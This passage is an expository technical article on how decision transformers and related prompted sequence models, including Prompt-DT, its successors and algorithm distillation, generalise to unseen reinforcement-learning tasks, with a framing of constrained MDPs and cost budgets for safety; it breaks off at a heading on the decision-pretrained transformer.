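# How Prompted Sequence Models Generalise to Unseen Reinforcement Learning Tasks, and What This Means for Safety

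## Tasks, costs and the decision transformer

In reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent takes a series of actions, receives a numerical reward for what follows, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Most RL methods produce a controller for one problem, and a new problem requires new training. In 2021 researchers introduced the decision transformer, which adapts an approach from language models. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind those models, trained on records of past behaviour to predict the next action, much as a language model predicts the next word. Later work showed that such a network can sometimes act in a task absent from its training, with no change to its weights, if its input includes some material about that task, such as a few steps of a demonstration or the record of the network's own attempts. A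 network that learns its task from its input in this way is called a prompted sequence model.

Doing well on a new task and doing no damage there are different achievements, and RL theory measures them with different numbers.

### Reward, cost and budget

Suppose a robot has to cross a room from one door to another, and the floor has wet patches where it may slip. At each time step the robot is in a state, such as its position and speed, and takes an action, which is a command to its wheels. It then receives a reward of 1 point for passing a halfway marker, 2 for reaching the far door, and 0 otherwise. One attempt at the crossing is an episode, and the record of its states, actions and rewards is a trajectory. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

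A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function, and a distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. The sum of rewards over an episode is the return, and the goal of ordinary RL is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Many definitions also include a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

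A task is one such process. Moving the far door or making the floor more slippery gives the robot a different task. An unseen task is one that was absent from training. It may lie inside the range of the training tasks (a door between two positions that training covered) or outside it.

So far nothing penalises the robot for driving through the wet. A designer could subtract points for it, but then enough reward would pay for any amount of slipping. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps separate accounts instead. It adds a cost function and a limit on total cost, the cost budget $\kappa$. Writing $R(\tau)$ for the total reward of a trajectory $\tau$ and $C(\tau)$ for its total cost, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the aim as finding the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected reward, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(\tau)]$,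 among all policies whose expected cost stays within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C(\tau)] \le \kappa .$$

The designer decides what counts as a cost. It can be an indicator, such as 1 for every step on a wet patch, or vary with the distance to the edge of the patch. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives both forms. A task can also have several costs, each with its own limit, as defined in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025).

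The constraint applies to the average cost, so a single episode can exceed the budget. Suppose the budget is 1, and in ten crossings the robot stays dry nine times and spends ten steps in the wet once. The average cost is 1, so the policy meets its budget, although one crossing cost ten times that amount. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that any budget above zero permits some cost in some cases. Only a budget of zero prevents this, because costs are never negative and can average zero only if every episode has zero cost. The constraint must also hold in the real room, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines both expectations under the true dynamics, which the agent does not know. A robot that keeps within budget in a simulation of the floor may still exceed it on the real floor.

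### Learning from a log

Classical RL works by trial and error, so the robot starts by driving at random across a wet floor. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the alternative. The learner trains only on a dataset of trajectories, collected once by a behaviour policy it may not know, and the learned policy does not act in the environment until training is over. This suits fields such as driving and healthcare, where practice is dangerous, but the learner cannot test its guesses. If the dataset contains no trajectory along the left wall, nothing in training corrects a wrong estimate of what happens there, and a policy that drifts away from the logged behaviour soon reaches states the data do not cover.

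Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to learn from a log. It trains a model by supervised learning to predict the logged action from the state. It doesn't use reward, so the model copies good and bad driving in the proportions in which they appear in the log.

In their basic form, offline RL and behaviour cloning aim at one task, while meta-reinforcement learning aims at many. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) defines meta-reinforcement learning as learning the learning algorithm itself. The agent trains on many tasks from some distribution so that it can adapt to a new task from the same distribution with little data. It often adapts by updating its weights. Model-agnostic meta-learning, the best-known example, searches for initial weights from which a few gradient steps on the new task give a good policy. These methods presuppose a training distribution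 broad enough to include the new tasks, as the benchmark paper *Meta-World* (2019) notes.

### The decision transformer, step by step

Most offline RL methods estimate a value function, the reward an agent can expect from each state onwards, and use it to improve the policy. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) trains the policy by prediction alone, without a value function.

Their model turns each time step into three tokens: a return-to-go, a state and an action. The return-to-go is the reward still to come in the episode,

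$$\hat{R}_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T .$$

The model uses the return-to-go instead of the raw reward because the action should depend on the reward someone wants from now on, and past rewards do not contain that information. A learned linear layer converts each token into a vector of standard length (a convolutional network does this for camera images). The model then adds another learned vector that marks the time step and is the same for all three tokens in that step.

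The transformer then processes the last $K$ steps, which make up $3K$ tokens. Its central operation is attention, which computes a weighted average over tokens for each token in the window. The network learns to compute each weight from the content of the two tokens involved. A causal mask limits each token's average to itself and the tokens before it. The network predicts action $a_t$ at the position of state $s_t$, so the prediction can use $\hat{R}_t$, $s_t$ and everything earlier in the window, but not $a_t$ or anything later.

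Training compares the model's predicted actions with the logged ones. The loss is mean squared error for continuous actions, such as wheel speeds, and cross-entropy for discrete ones, such as the buttons of a video game. Cross-entropy penalises the model for giving the logged action a low probability. Chen and colleagues also tried having the model predict states and returns, but found that this did not improve performance.

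This is close to behaviour cloning with one extra input, which is useful because it can be read from the log in hindsight. A clumsy crossing of a room that earned 1 point can then still serve as a good training example of how to earn 1 point.

Here is one logged crossing of four steps, with rewards 0, 1, 0 and 2.

| Step | Return-to-go | State | Logged action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | at the first door | ahead | 0 |
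| 2 | 3 | just short of the marker | ahead | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | past the marker, wet patch ahead | left | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | clear of the patch | ahead | 2 |

The returns-to-go are 3, 3, 2, 2: each is the sum of the rewards from its own row downwards. At step 3, if the window covers at least three steps, the model's input for the prediction is

$$(3,\ s_1,\ a_1,\ 3,\ s_2,\ a_2,\ 2,\ s_3),$$

and the target is $a_3$, "left". In words, the training example pairs this history, and the fact that 2 more points followed, with the turn that the robot made.

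At test time no hindsight is available, so the user fills in the first return-to-go with a target. The loop is short:

1. The user sets a target return, here 3, and the environment supplies the first state.
2. The model predicts an action and the robot carries it out.
3. The environment returns a reward and a new state.
4. The program subtracts the reward from the return-to-go, appends the new tokens, drops whatever is older than $K$ steps, and goes back to step 2.

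If the crossing goes as in the log, subtracting each reward from the target return again gives returns-to-go of 3, 3, 2, 2. Now suppose the robot swings wide at step 2 and misses the marker. The reward is 0, so the return-to-go at step 3 is still 3, but only the 2 points for the door remain. No logged trajectory collects 3 points from there, so the model's next action is an extrapolation. The method conditions actions on the target return but does not ensure that the robot achieves it.

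Chen and colleagues varied the target return over a wide range, and the model's returns followed it closely in the video game Pong and in two simulated walking tasks. In another game, Seaquest, it also helped to set the target above the return of the best episode in the data, though the model's overall score there was 2.5 on a scale where a professional player scores 100. On a standard set of locomotion datasets, where an expert scores 100, the decision transformer averaged 74.7, against 63.9 for conservative Q-learning, then a leading offline method.

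"Decision Transformer: Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling" also tests behaviour cloning on only the best tenth of the data. Over a set of control tasks, this averaged 56.7, against 56.1 for the decision transformer. So when data are plentiful, much of the benefit of the return-to-go comes from selecting good trajectories, although choosing the right fraction to clone takes trials in the environment, which the decision transformer doesn't need. The decision transformer did much better when data were scarce. In the game Breakout, using 1% of the available log, it scored 267.5, while cloning the best tenth scored 28.5.

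A decision transformer can select good trajectories but struggles to combine parts of different ones. If one logged trajectory starts well and another ends well, a value-based method can in principle join the two good halves, whereas a decision transformer has learned each action together with the total reward that its own trajectory went on to earn. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this problem, known as trajectory stitching, the central limitation of the approach and covers several variants that try to fix it.

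In 2021, Chen and colleagues found that cutting the transformer's window to a single step lowered its Pong score from 106.1 to 2.5. The current state should in principle have been enough to choose a good action, since each state already included several recent frames. They hypothesised that the log mixes the behaviour of many policies, and that the longer history lets the transformer identify which of them produced the actions.

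### One model, many tasks

Suppose a decision transformer trains on logs from many rooms. The far door is on the left in half of them and on the right in the other half, but the state contains only position and speed. At the first step, the model therefore receives the same input in every room, a target of 3 and the starting position. The prediction that minimises squared error is the average of the logged actions, and the average of "left" and "right" is straight ahead, into the wall between the doors.

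Beck and colleagues describe the problem in general terms. When there are many tasks, the true state consists of the task's identity and the state within that task, but the agent observes only the latter. A good policy must therefore use history. A decision transformer's input includes history, and a drop in the return-to-go after a reward is evidence about the task, so it would be reasonable to expect the model to adapt to the task after a few steps.

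In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain why it may not. In their example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A sequence model learns from records of the expert but isn't told where the prize is. When the model has to act, it picks each box with probability ½, which is reasonable. But in the records, the expert opens box 1 only when it holds the prize. So once the model has picked box 1 and that choice is part of its input, it predicts the prize with certainty, although the correct probability is still ½. It treats its own arbitrary choice as if an informed expert had made it. In the two-door rooms, a chance step to the left makes the input resemble the start of a left-door trajectory, so the model keeps predicting "left". To infer the task correctly, the model would have to count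 only the effects of its actions as evidence, not the actions themselves.

Ortega and colleagues extend the argument to target returns. If a user asks for a return of 10, and only some of the training rooms ever yielded 10, the prediction shifts towards the actions that worked in those rooms, whatever room the robot is in. They add that the problem largely goes away when observations reveal the task, as a camera image showing the door would.

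Experiments confirm this difficulty. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Prompting Decision Transformer for Few-Shot Policy Generalization*, trained a plain decision transformer on several families of simulated control tasks as a baseline for their own method, and it performed poorly. In one family, a cheetah-like robot has to run either forwards or backwards. The model did poorly even though it was tested on the same two tasks it had trained on, because the return-to-go carried too little information to tell them apart. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, faced the same ambiguity at a larger scale, with one network for 604 tasks, many of which shared a body, an observation format and a set of actions. Both groups responded by putting a trajectory prompt, which is part of a demonstration of the current task, before the model's recent history.

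Costs are harder to infer than rewards because a plain decision transformer receives some information about rewards through the return-to-go but has no token for cost. Suppose two rooms have the same dynamics and rewards and differ only in where driving counts as dangerous. The same actions produce the same states and rewards in both rooms, so the model cannot tell them apart from a history of any length unless the input also includes costs, for instance as a cost-to-go, the counterpart of the return-to-go.

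## How a demonstration prompt tells the model its task

Suppose someone who knows where the door is drives the robot through a left-door room, and a few steps of this drive go into the model's input before it has to act. The model can then use those steps to predict "left" at the first step, where a plain decision transformer could only average. Xu and colleagues developed this idea into a method called Prompt-DT. Most later work on prompted decision transformers starts from their design and reuses their test problems.

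### How Prompt-DT works

The method assumes a small set of demonstrations for every task, including the ones it will meet only at test time. A program picks $J$ episodes from this set, cuts a segment of $H$ consecutive steps out of each, and joins the segments. The result is a trajectory prompt of $K^\star = JH$ steps,

$$\tau^\star = (\hat{R}^\star_1, s^\star_1, a^\star_1, \dots, \hat{R}^\star_{K^\star}, s^\star_{K^\star}, a^\star_{K^\star}),$$

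where the star marks whatever comes from the demonstration. The prompt is much shorter than an episode; in most of the experiments it is a single segment of five steps. It goes in front of the last $K$ steps of the model's own episode, so the transformer processes $3(K^\star + K)$ tokens. With $K = 20$ and a five-step prompt that makes 75. The network itself is an ordinary decision transformer, and a small one, with three layers and vectors of length 128.

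In each round of training, the program samples eight pairs from every training task. Each pair consists of a prompt and a stretch of logged history from the same task, though not necessarily from the same episode. The program pools the pairs from all tasks into one batch and takes one gradient step on the squared error between predicted and logged actions in both the prompt and the history. Xu and colleagues pool the tasks because this makes training more stable than updating on one task at a time.

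This loss does not refer to the task's identity. The network learns to use the prompt because doing so lowers the error, as it would at the first step in the two-door rooms. The program also draws a new prompt for each pair, which makes it harder for the network to memorise one segment per task.

A prompt should also reduce the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, in which a model treats its own arbitrary choice as if an expert had made it. The actions in the prompt are sound evidence about the task because they come from a demonstrator who knew it, and they enter the input before the model chooses any actions.

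At test time the user supplies a target return and a few steps of demonstration from the new task, never more than 15 in these experiments. The history starts as zeros, and the decision transformer runs its usual loop with the prompt in front. The model's weights do not change. For each new task, therefore, someone has to record a demonstration, and the user needs some knowledge of the task to choose a sensible target return.

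### The experiments

Xu and colleagues tested the method on five families of simulated control tasks.

| Family | What differs between tasks | Training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah-vel | target speed of a two-legged runner, from 0 to 3 | 35 | 5 |
| Ant-dir | direction in which a four-legged robot should run | 45 | 5 |
| Dial | key on a number pad that a robot arm should reach | 6 | 4 |
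| Meta-World reach | point in space that a robot arm should reach | 15 | 5 |
| Cheetah-dir | running forwards or backwards | 2 | the same 2 |

Cheetah-dir has no unseen tasks, so a good score there shows only that the model can tell two familiar tasks apart. In Cheetah-vel and Ant-dir the test tasks are unseen but lie inside the range of the training tasks. Dial is less clear-cut. Its test keys are 6, 7, 9 and 0, and on an ordinary number pad the 0 lies beyond all the keys used in training. (On tasks clearly outside the range, Prompt-DT's results were far more erratic, and on Meta-World's ML10 set of distinct skills it failed to generalise.)

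Prompt-DT beat the unprompted decision transformer by a wide margin in all five families. Xu and colleagues present this as learning curves, but *Prompt Tuning with Diffusion for Few-Shot Pre-trained Policy Generalization* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for four of the families. An expert prompt raised the return from 110.5 to 420.2 in Ant-dir and from 264.1 to 469.8 in Meta-World reach. In Cheetah-vel, where the reward is a penalty for missing the target speed and a perfect score is 0, the return rose from −146.6 to −43.5.

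Xu and colleagues also trained a prompted form of behaviour cloning, which keeps the prompt but drops the return-to-go from the history. It did about as well as Prompt-DT in four families. In Dial it did worse than Prompt-DT and no better than the unprompted decision transformer, so the model needed both the prompt and the return-to-go in that family.

The non-transformer baseline was MACAW (Meta-Actor Critic with Advantage Weighting), which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2021 for meta-reinforcement learning from logged data. It builds on model-agnostic meta-learning and takes gradient steps on each new task to train a value function and a policy together. The policy learns to imitate logged actions, with more weight on those that turned out better than the value function predicted. Because MACAW updates its parameters for every new task, it needs enough data from that task to estimate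 a useful gradient.

In the main comparison, both methods had the same amount of data from the new task, so MACAW had to adapt from a batch as small as the prompt. Prompt-DT approached its best performance much faster in every environment except Dial. This is a harsh test of MACAW, whose published results used batches of 256 steps. But Prompt-DT with five steps also beat those published results in Cheetah-vel and Ant-dir, and matched them in Cheetah-dir. In Meta-World reach, MACAW with 256 steps started more slowly than Prompt-DT but eventually matched it.

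The advantage disappears once data from the new task are plentiful. In an experiment reported in an appendix, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned an unprompted cloning model for 100 gradient steps with batches of 1,280. It scored 930 in Cheetah-dir, −32 in Cheetah-vel and 470 in Ant-dir, compared with 927, −38 and 367 for Prompt-DT with a five-step prompt. The prompt therefore reduces the data and computation needed on the new task, but it doesn't raise the highest score a model can reach.

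### What the prompt conveys

A demonstration could identify the task, so that the model can apply a skill it already has, or it could show the model how to do something new. Xu and colleagues intended the prompt to identify the task and kept it too short for the model to imitate an episode from it. Their test of prompt length is consistent with that intention.

| Prompt steps $K^\star$ | Segments $J$ | Steps per segment $H$ | Cheetah-dir | Cheetah-vel | Ant-dir |
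|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 926.46 ± 2.87 | −45.26 ± 2.87 | 409.81 ± 9.69 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 927.20 ± 18.02 | −37.92 ± 4.56 | 367.12 ± 10.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 925.00 ± 1.41 | −38.43 ± 2.14 | 382.94 ± 25.21 |
| 40 | 2 | 20 | 926.87 ± 9.30 | −34.43 ± 2.33 | 323.83 ± 9.33 |

In Cheetah-dir, a two-step prompt does as well as a forty-step one. In Cheetah-vel, a forty-step prompt scores about 11 points higher than a two-step one, a small gain compared with the roughly 100 points between having a prompt and having none. In Ant-dir, the shortest prompt does best. Xu and colleagues conjecture that the Ant-dir log contains some failed episodes, which would weaken prompts built from several episodes. That could explain the last row, but not why five steps from a single episode do worse than two.

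Two steps of a running demonstration are too few to teach a model to run, so the skill must already be in the weights, and the prompt identifies which variant the task calls for. The near-tie between Prompt-DT and prompted cloning also suggests this, since in four of the five families the return-to-go in the history added almost nothing once the prompt had identified the task. However, Xu and colleagues expect the order of steps in the prompt to matter more in tasks such as manipulating tools in sequence, which these families don't include.

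Xu and colleagues' experiment on prompt quality seems at first to support the other view. They divided a learning agent's training log from Cheetah-vel into random, medium and expert data, taken from the first, middle and last 500 trajectories. A model trained on expert data did well with expert or medium prompts and badly with random ones. They conclude that Prompt-DT tries to match the quality of its prompt, which sounds like imitation of the demonstrator's skill level, whether high or low.

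I think misidentification explains the result about as well, at least for target speeds. The state includes the cheetah's speed, so in expert data the demonstrator's speed is enough to identify the target. A slow, unskilled demonstrator then looks like an expert with a slow target. The rewards in the prompt would distinguish the two, but a model trained only on expert prompts could usually identify the target without them. The figures of Hu and colleagues are compatible with this. With random prompts, the score on Cheetah-vel fell to −127.7, hardly better than with no prompt. The score on Cheetah-dir, where the model only has to choose between two familiar directions, was 935.3, compared with 934.6 with expert prompts.

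Expert and medium prompts did not help a model trained on random data at all. Xu and colleagues suspect that the tasks look too much alike in random data for the network to learn to use the prompt. Such data also contain little competent running for a prompt to select.

### Replacing the demonstration with a number

If a prompt only identifies the task, a direct description of the task should work just as well. Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Minimalist Prompt for Zero-Shot Policy Learning* by giving the decision transformer the task parameter (the quantity that differs between tasks) instead of a demonstration. This parameter is the target speed in Cheetah-vel, the direction in Ant-dir and the target position for the robot arm. They also tried adding learned vectors to the parameter. These vectors are trained along with the weights, are the same for every task and stay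 fixed at test time.

The scores below are for unseen tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert for that task scores 100. In the three robot-arm problems at the top and the two below them, the test goals are new but come from the same distribution as the training goals.

| Problem | No prompt | Demonstration | Task parameter | Parameter and learned vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
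| Pick and place | 51.63 | 82.50 | 92.58 | 92.52 |
| Reach | 63.35 | 96.24 | 98.25 | 98.58 |
| Push | 113.39 | 132.91 | 142.42 | 159.88 |
| Ant-dir | 37.55 | 89.04 | 89.96 | 110.35 |
| Cheetah-vel | 48.72 | 91.64 | 92.29 | 88.43 |

The parameter alone matches or beats the demonstration in every row. For most rows it is safer to say that it matches, because each figure averages three runs, and in Push the demonstration's score varied by 50 points between runs. The gap is clearest in pick and place. The two kinds of prompt scored about the same on training tasks (100.28 for demonstrations and 99.63 for parameters), but the demonstration's score fell much further on unseen tasks. The robot could evidently still pick things up, so the model presumably had trouble working out the target from an unfamiliar demonstration.

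Song and colleagues also trained on worse data in Cheetah-vel. The model that received the exact target speed scored 92.29 when trained on expert data, 19.30 when trained on medium data and 17.41 when trained on random data. A perfect description of the task therefore helps little if the network has not learned the skill. This supports the simpler reading of Xu and colleagues' result with random data.

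Two further experiments went slightly against the parameter. In a maze, with new goal locations, it scored 17.58 and the demonstration 18.34, a difference well within the noise. The other experiment used the ten training skills of ML10, such as closing a drawer and pressing a button, with new positions for the objects and targets. Here the parameter scored 57.85 and the demonstration 63.14. One might suspect that a target position is too little to go on when the robot also has to work out which skill to use. But adding the learned vectors raised the score to 74.56, and these vectors are the same for all tasks and so cannot carry information about any one of them. Whatever the model was missing, it wasn't a fuller description of the task. (Song and colleagues did not add learned vectors to the demonstration, so 74.56 against 63.14 isn't a like-for-like comparison.)

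The equal scores are compatible with Song and colleagues' suggestion that the network internally recovers the target speed from a demonstration, but they don't prove it, because other explanations also fit. A task parameter is available only if someone knows which quantity distinguishes the tasks and can measure it, which is easy for a target position and much harder for a worn joint or a slippery floor. *LLM-Driven Policy Diffusion* (2025) therefore combines a description in words with a demonstration, on the grounds that a demonstration captures how the environment responds to actions. A short demonstration may also leave out a constraint, since Prompt-DT's prompt has no token for cost.

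### Better prompts, and which of them need updates

Prompt-DT uses the same few steps as its prompt for the whole episode. Wang, Wang and Qi (2024), in *Hierarchical Prompt Decision Transformer*, argue that this serves two purposes badly, and they separate them. Their method, HPDT, condenses a demonstration of $T$ transitions into a single global token,

$$g = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \sigma\big(h([\hat{R}^\star_t, s^\star_t, a^\star_t, s^\star_{t+1}, \hat{R}^\star_{t+1}])\big),$$

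where $h$ is a learned linear layer and $\sigma$ a fixed nonlinear function. Because $g$ is an average, the order of the transitions doesn't matter. The token sits at the front of the input and identifies the task. In addition, at every step of the episode a program searches the demonstration for the three moments most similar to the present one in state and return-to-go, averages their learned representations, and adds the result to the current tokens. The model thus has an indication of what the demonstrator did in a similar situation. The method updates nothing at test time, though the search makes it slower.

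Removing the global token lowered the Cheetah-dir score from 959.4 to 680.8, because the model confused forwards with backwards. Removing the step-by-step guidance instead hardly changed the Cheetah-dir score, but lowered the score in Cheetah-vel from −26.7 to −47.8 and in pick and place from 569.5 to 499.0, about the level of Prompt-DT. So a demonstration can improve performance more than it does in Prompt-DT. It is hard to say how much of this improvement comes from teaching, since the retrieved steps also come from the right task and help to identify it. In Cheetah-vel, for example, the method still scored −33.0 without the global token.

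Wang and colleagues also included two task families in which the robot's physical parameters vary, with the test robots drawn from the same families as the training robots. Prompt-DT scored 328.5 with a hopping robot and 347.4 with a walking one, while the demonstrations averaged 419.9 and 438.9. HPDT scored higher, at 352.6 and 367.3, but still below the demonstrations. In Ant-dir, where only the rewarded direction changes, both methods outscored the demonstrations. Differences in dynamics seem harder to convey through a prompt than differences in goal, though two families are limited evidence.

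*Pre-trained Language Models Improve the Few-shot Prompt Ability of Decision Transformer* (Yang and Xu, 2024) changes the network that processes the prompt and keeps the prompt itself the same. The method, LPDT, starts from the weights of DistilGPT2, a small language model, and adds new input and output layers for states and actions. Training freezes the old weights and learns a low-rank correction to them, $W = W_0 + AB$, where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices. An extra loss term trains the network to represent prompts from different tasks differently. One version trains a classifier to identify the task from the prompt, and the other uses a contrastive loss that makes the representations of matching prompts more similar and those of other prompts less similar. LPDT updates nothing at test time either.

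The gains are smaller than the title suggests. In Cheetah-dir, the better version of the method scored 951.7 against 933.9 for Prompt-DT, but Prompt-DT did better on both Meta-World problems. Yang and Xu attribute this to how different language is from robot control. Since the method changes both the initial weights and the loss, we can't tell from the comparison which change caused the gains.

The remaining two methods do update something when they meet a new task, though not the main network. Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposed Prompt Decision Transformer for Efficient Unseen Task Generalization*, replace the demonstration with a prompt made of learned numbers. In their method, DPDT, the prompt for training task $k$ is

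$$P^*_k = P_c \circ (v_k \otimes u_k),$$

where $P_c$ is a matrix common to all tasks, $v_k$ and $u_k$ are small factors specific to the task whose product has the same shape as $P_c$, and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. The split is meant to keep what is particular to one task out of the common part. The network around the prompt is a frozen language model, GPT-2, and the trained parameters make up about 1% of the total.

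For an unseen task, DPDT keeps $P_c$ and tunes it. If a demonstration is available, it fine-tunes $P_c$ on that single trajectory. If not, the agent takes random actions in the new task, and DPDT adjusts $P_c$ until the mean and variance of each layer's activations resemble those from training. Zheng and colleagues call the second setting zero-shot, although our robot would still have to start by driving at random across the wet floor.

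The results without demonstrations are the most direct evidence of how much Prompt-DT depends on its prompt. In Cheetah-dir, it scored 934.78 with demonstrations of the test task and −7.92 without them. In Cheetah-vel, its score fell from −37.80 to −192.38. DPDT scored somewhat better without demonstrations, at 50.32 and −139.88, but these are still failures compared with the prompted scores. DPDT's method of making the network's activity resemble its activity in training apparently does little to establish which way to run.

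Hu and colleagues instead generate the prompt with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise step by step into something resembling its training data. The model produces trajectory prompts for a given series of returns-to-go. A generator trained only to imitate existing prompts could at best match them, so they add a second loss that favours prompts that lead the frozen decision transformer to predict the right actions. When the gradients of the two losses conflict, the method removes the part of the second that opposes the first. For a new task, it tunes the generator, which is about 1% the size of the policy, on a few expert trajectories.

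An earlier method, Prompt-Tuning DT, adjusted an existing prompt directly, and its results depended heavily on that prompt. In Cheetah-vel, it scored −42.1 starting from an expert prompt and −89.2 from a random one, while the diffusion method scored −32.6 and −33.5 respectively. Averaged over four families, the diffusion method scored 474.4, compared with 445.3 for Prompt-DT with plain expert prompts and 496.6 for fine-tuning the whole network on the task's full data.

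Each cell in the table below gives Prompt-DT's score and then the successor's, both from the same study. Yang and Xu have two entries, one for the classifier version and one for the contrastive version. The DPDT figures are for the setting with a demonstration.

| Method | Updated at test time | Cheetah-vel | Ant-dir | Meta-World reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPDT (Wang and colleagues) | nothing | −37.9; −26.7 | 375.6; 383.3 | 4827.2; 4832.2 |
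| LPDT (Yang and Xu) | nothing | −34.7; −31.6 or −36.0 | 396.1; 374.1 or 412.5 | 692.3; 497.6 or 528.2 |
| DPDT (Zheng and colleagues) | common prompt | −37.8; −30.7 | 412.0; 384.3 | not tested |
| Diffusion prompts (Hu and colleagues) | prompt generator | −43.5; −35.3 | 420.2; 432.1 | 469.8; 555.7 |

In Cheetah-vel almost every successor improves on Prompt-DT, and in Ant-dir about half do, by small margins. In the last column, Prompt-DT's own result in Meta-World reach ranges from 470 to 4,827, so the studies can't all be measuring the same thing, and one should compare scores only within a study. Yang and Xu's published comparison with the diffusion method has this problem because it sets their own runs beside figures copied from Hu and colleagues.

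Newer work has the same problem. *Language Model Augmented Decision Transformer for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a text description of the task with a little data from it. On unseen tasks, its method scored −94.1 in Cheetah-vel, against −140.2 for Prompt-DT, and 237.5 in Ant-dir, against 213.6. But Prompt-DT's −140.2 is close to what Hu and colleagues found with no prompt, and the new method's −94.1 is far below what the original Prompt-DT achieved in 2022. The paper's headline gain of 25% averages returns with a percentage success rate, so it has no clear meaning.

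Other recent work moves away from the raw demonstration. *DT-JEPA* (2026) describes Meta-DT, a 2024 method that conditions the transformer on a representation of the task taken from a learned model of the environment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still lists the choice of prompt as an open issue for Prompt-DT.

*Vintix II* (2026) also uses demonstrations as prompts, but for a wider range of problems. It tests one model on 46 held-out tasks from ten domains, with a limited set of expert demonstrations for each. In four domains, the model reached more than 75% of the demonstrator's performance: 102% in driving, 100% in a set of control problems, and 92% and 78% in two simulations of energy use in buildings.

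## How a model adapts from its own interaction history

Prompt-DT and its successors mostly rely on a recorded demonstration of the new task. If nobody can record one, for example by driving a robot through a room, the model has to fill its context by acting. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, distinguish between learning from a supplied prompt and learning "incrementally", through trial and error. One network can do both, as in *Vintix II*, where the model starts either from fixed demonstrations or from an empty context.

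Learning of the second kind is in-context reinforcement learning (ICRL). Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, give a notation for it, which they later extend to costs in two methods called SCARED and Safe AD. Let $\tau_j$ be the $j$-th episode in the new task. At step $t$ of episode $k$, the context is

$$H_t^k = (\tau_1, \dots, \tau_{k-1}, \tau_k^t),$$

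where $\tau_k^t$ is the part of the current episode that has already happened. The policy is $\pi_{\theta_*}(a \mid s, H_t^k)$, with weights $\theta_*$ that stay fixed after training. The model does ICRL if its expected return rises with the episode number $k$ while only $H$ changes. Prompt-DT doesn't meet this definition. It starts every episode with the same kind of prompt and no memory of earlier attempts, so its tenth episode is on average no better than its first.

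### Algorithm distillation

Laskin and colleagues' simplest navigation problem is the dark room, a 9 by 9 grid with a hidden goal. The agent starts each episode in the centre and has 20 steps, and at each step it can move one cell or stay put. It observes only its own coordinates and receives a reward of 1 for every step at the goal and 0 elsewhere, so it has to search for the goal in its first episode in a new room. Once it has found the goal, it can walk straight there in later episodes in at most eight steps.

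Algorithm distillation (AD) produces a network that behaves in this way.

1. For each of many goals, run an ordinary RL algorithm from scratch and save everything it does, from its first random steps to its final competent ones. Laskin and colleagues collected 2,000 of these learning histories for the dark environments, using a standard gradient-based algorithm called A3C.
2. Cut windows of several consecutive episodes out of the histories, and train a transformer to predict each logged action from what came before it.
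3. Put the trained network in a room with a new goal, with fixed weights and an empty context. A program appends each observation, action and reward, and drops the oldest entries when the context is full.

The loss in the second step is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\big),$$

where $n$ numbers the histories, $o_t$ is the current observation and $h_{t-1}$ the history before it. This is behaviour cloning without a return-to-go. The difference lies in the data, which record an algorithm getting better. In a learning history, the agent behaves slightly better in episode 50 than in episodes 47 to 49. To predict its actions accurately, the network has to work out from the context how good the policy currently is and where the rewards came from, and then predict something a little better. At deployment the network's own actions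 enter the context, the next prediction improves on those, and the return climbs.

A window covering a single episode can't produce this effect. The source policy hardly changes within 20 steps, so the window shows behaviour at one level of skill, and the most accurate prediction is that behaviour will continue at that level. The window also lacks the reward that revealed the goal's location, because that reward came in an earlier episode. When Laskin and colleagues varied the window length, near-optimal learning required a window of two to four episodes. Weak signs of learning appeared with a window of about one episode, probably because a sliding window of that size still holds most of the previous episode when a new one begins.

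A control network of the same kind as AD's, trained only on expert trajectories, failed to learn in most environments. Both networks were also started in the dark room with a context taken from a half-trained policy. The expert-trained network stayed roughly at that policy's level, much as Prompt-DT tended to match the quality of its prompt, while AD improved until its behaviour was nearly optimal.

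AD was also tested in a harder room, where the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door. Fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible combinations of key and door appeared in training. AD came close to the best possible return on mostly unseen combinations, all within the range of the training tasks. It needed fewer steps in a new task than A3C, the algorithm it had imitated, partly because A3C spread its experience over 100 parallel actors, whereas AD learned from the history of one actor at a time. The main limitation is that several whole episodes must fit into the context, and most problems of practical interest have long episodes.

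### The decision-pretrained transformer

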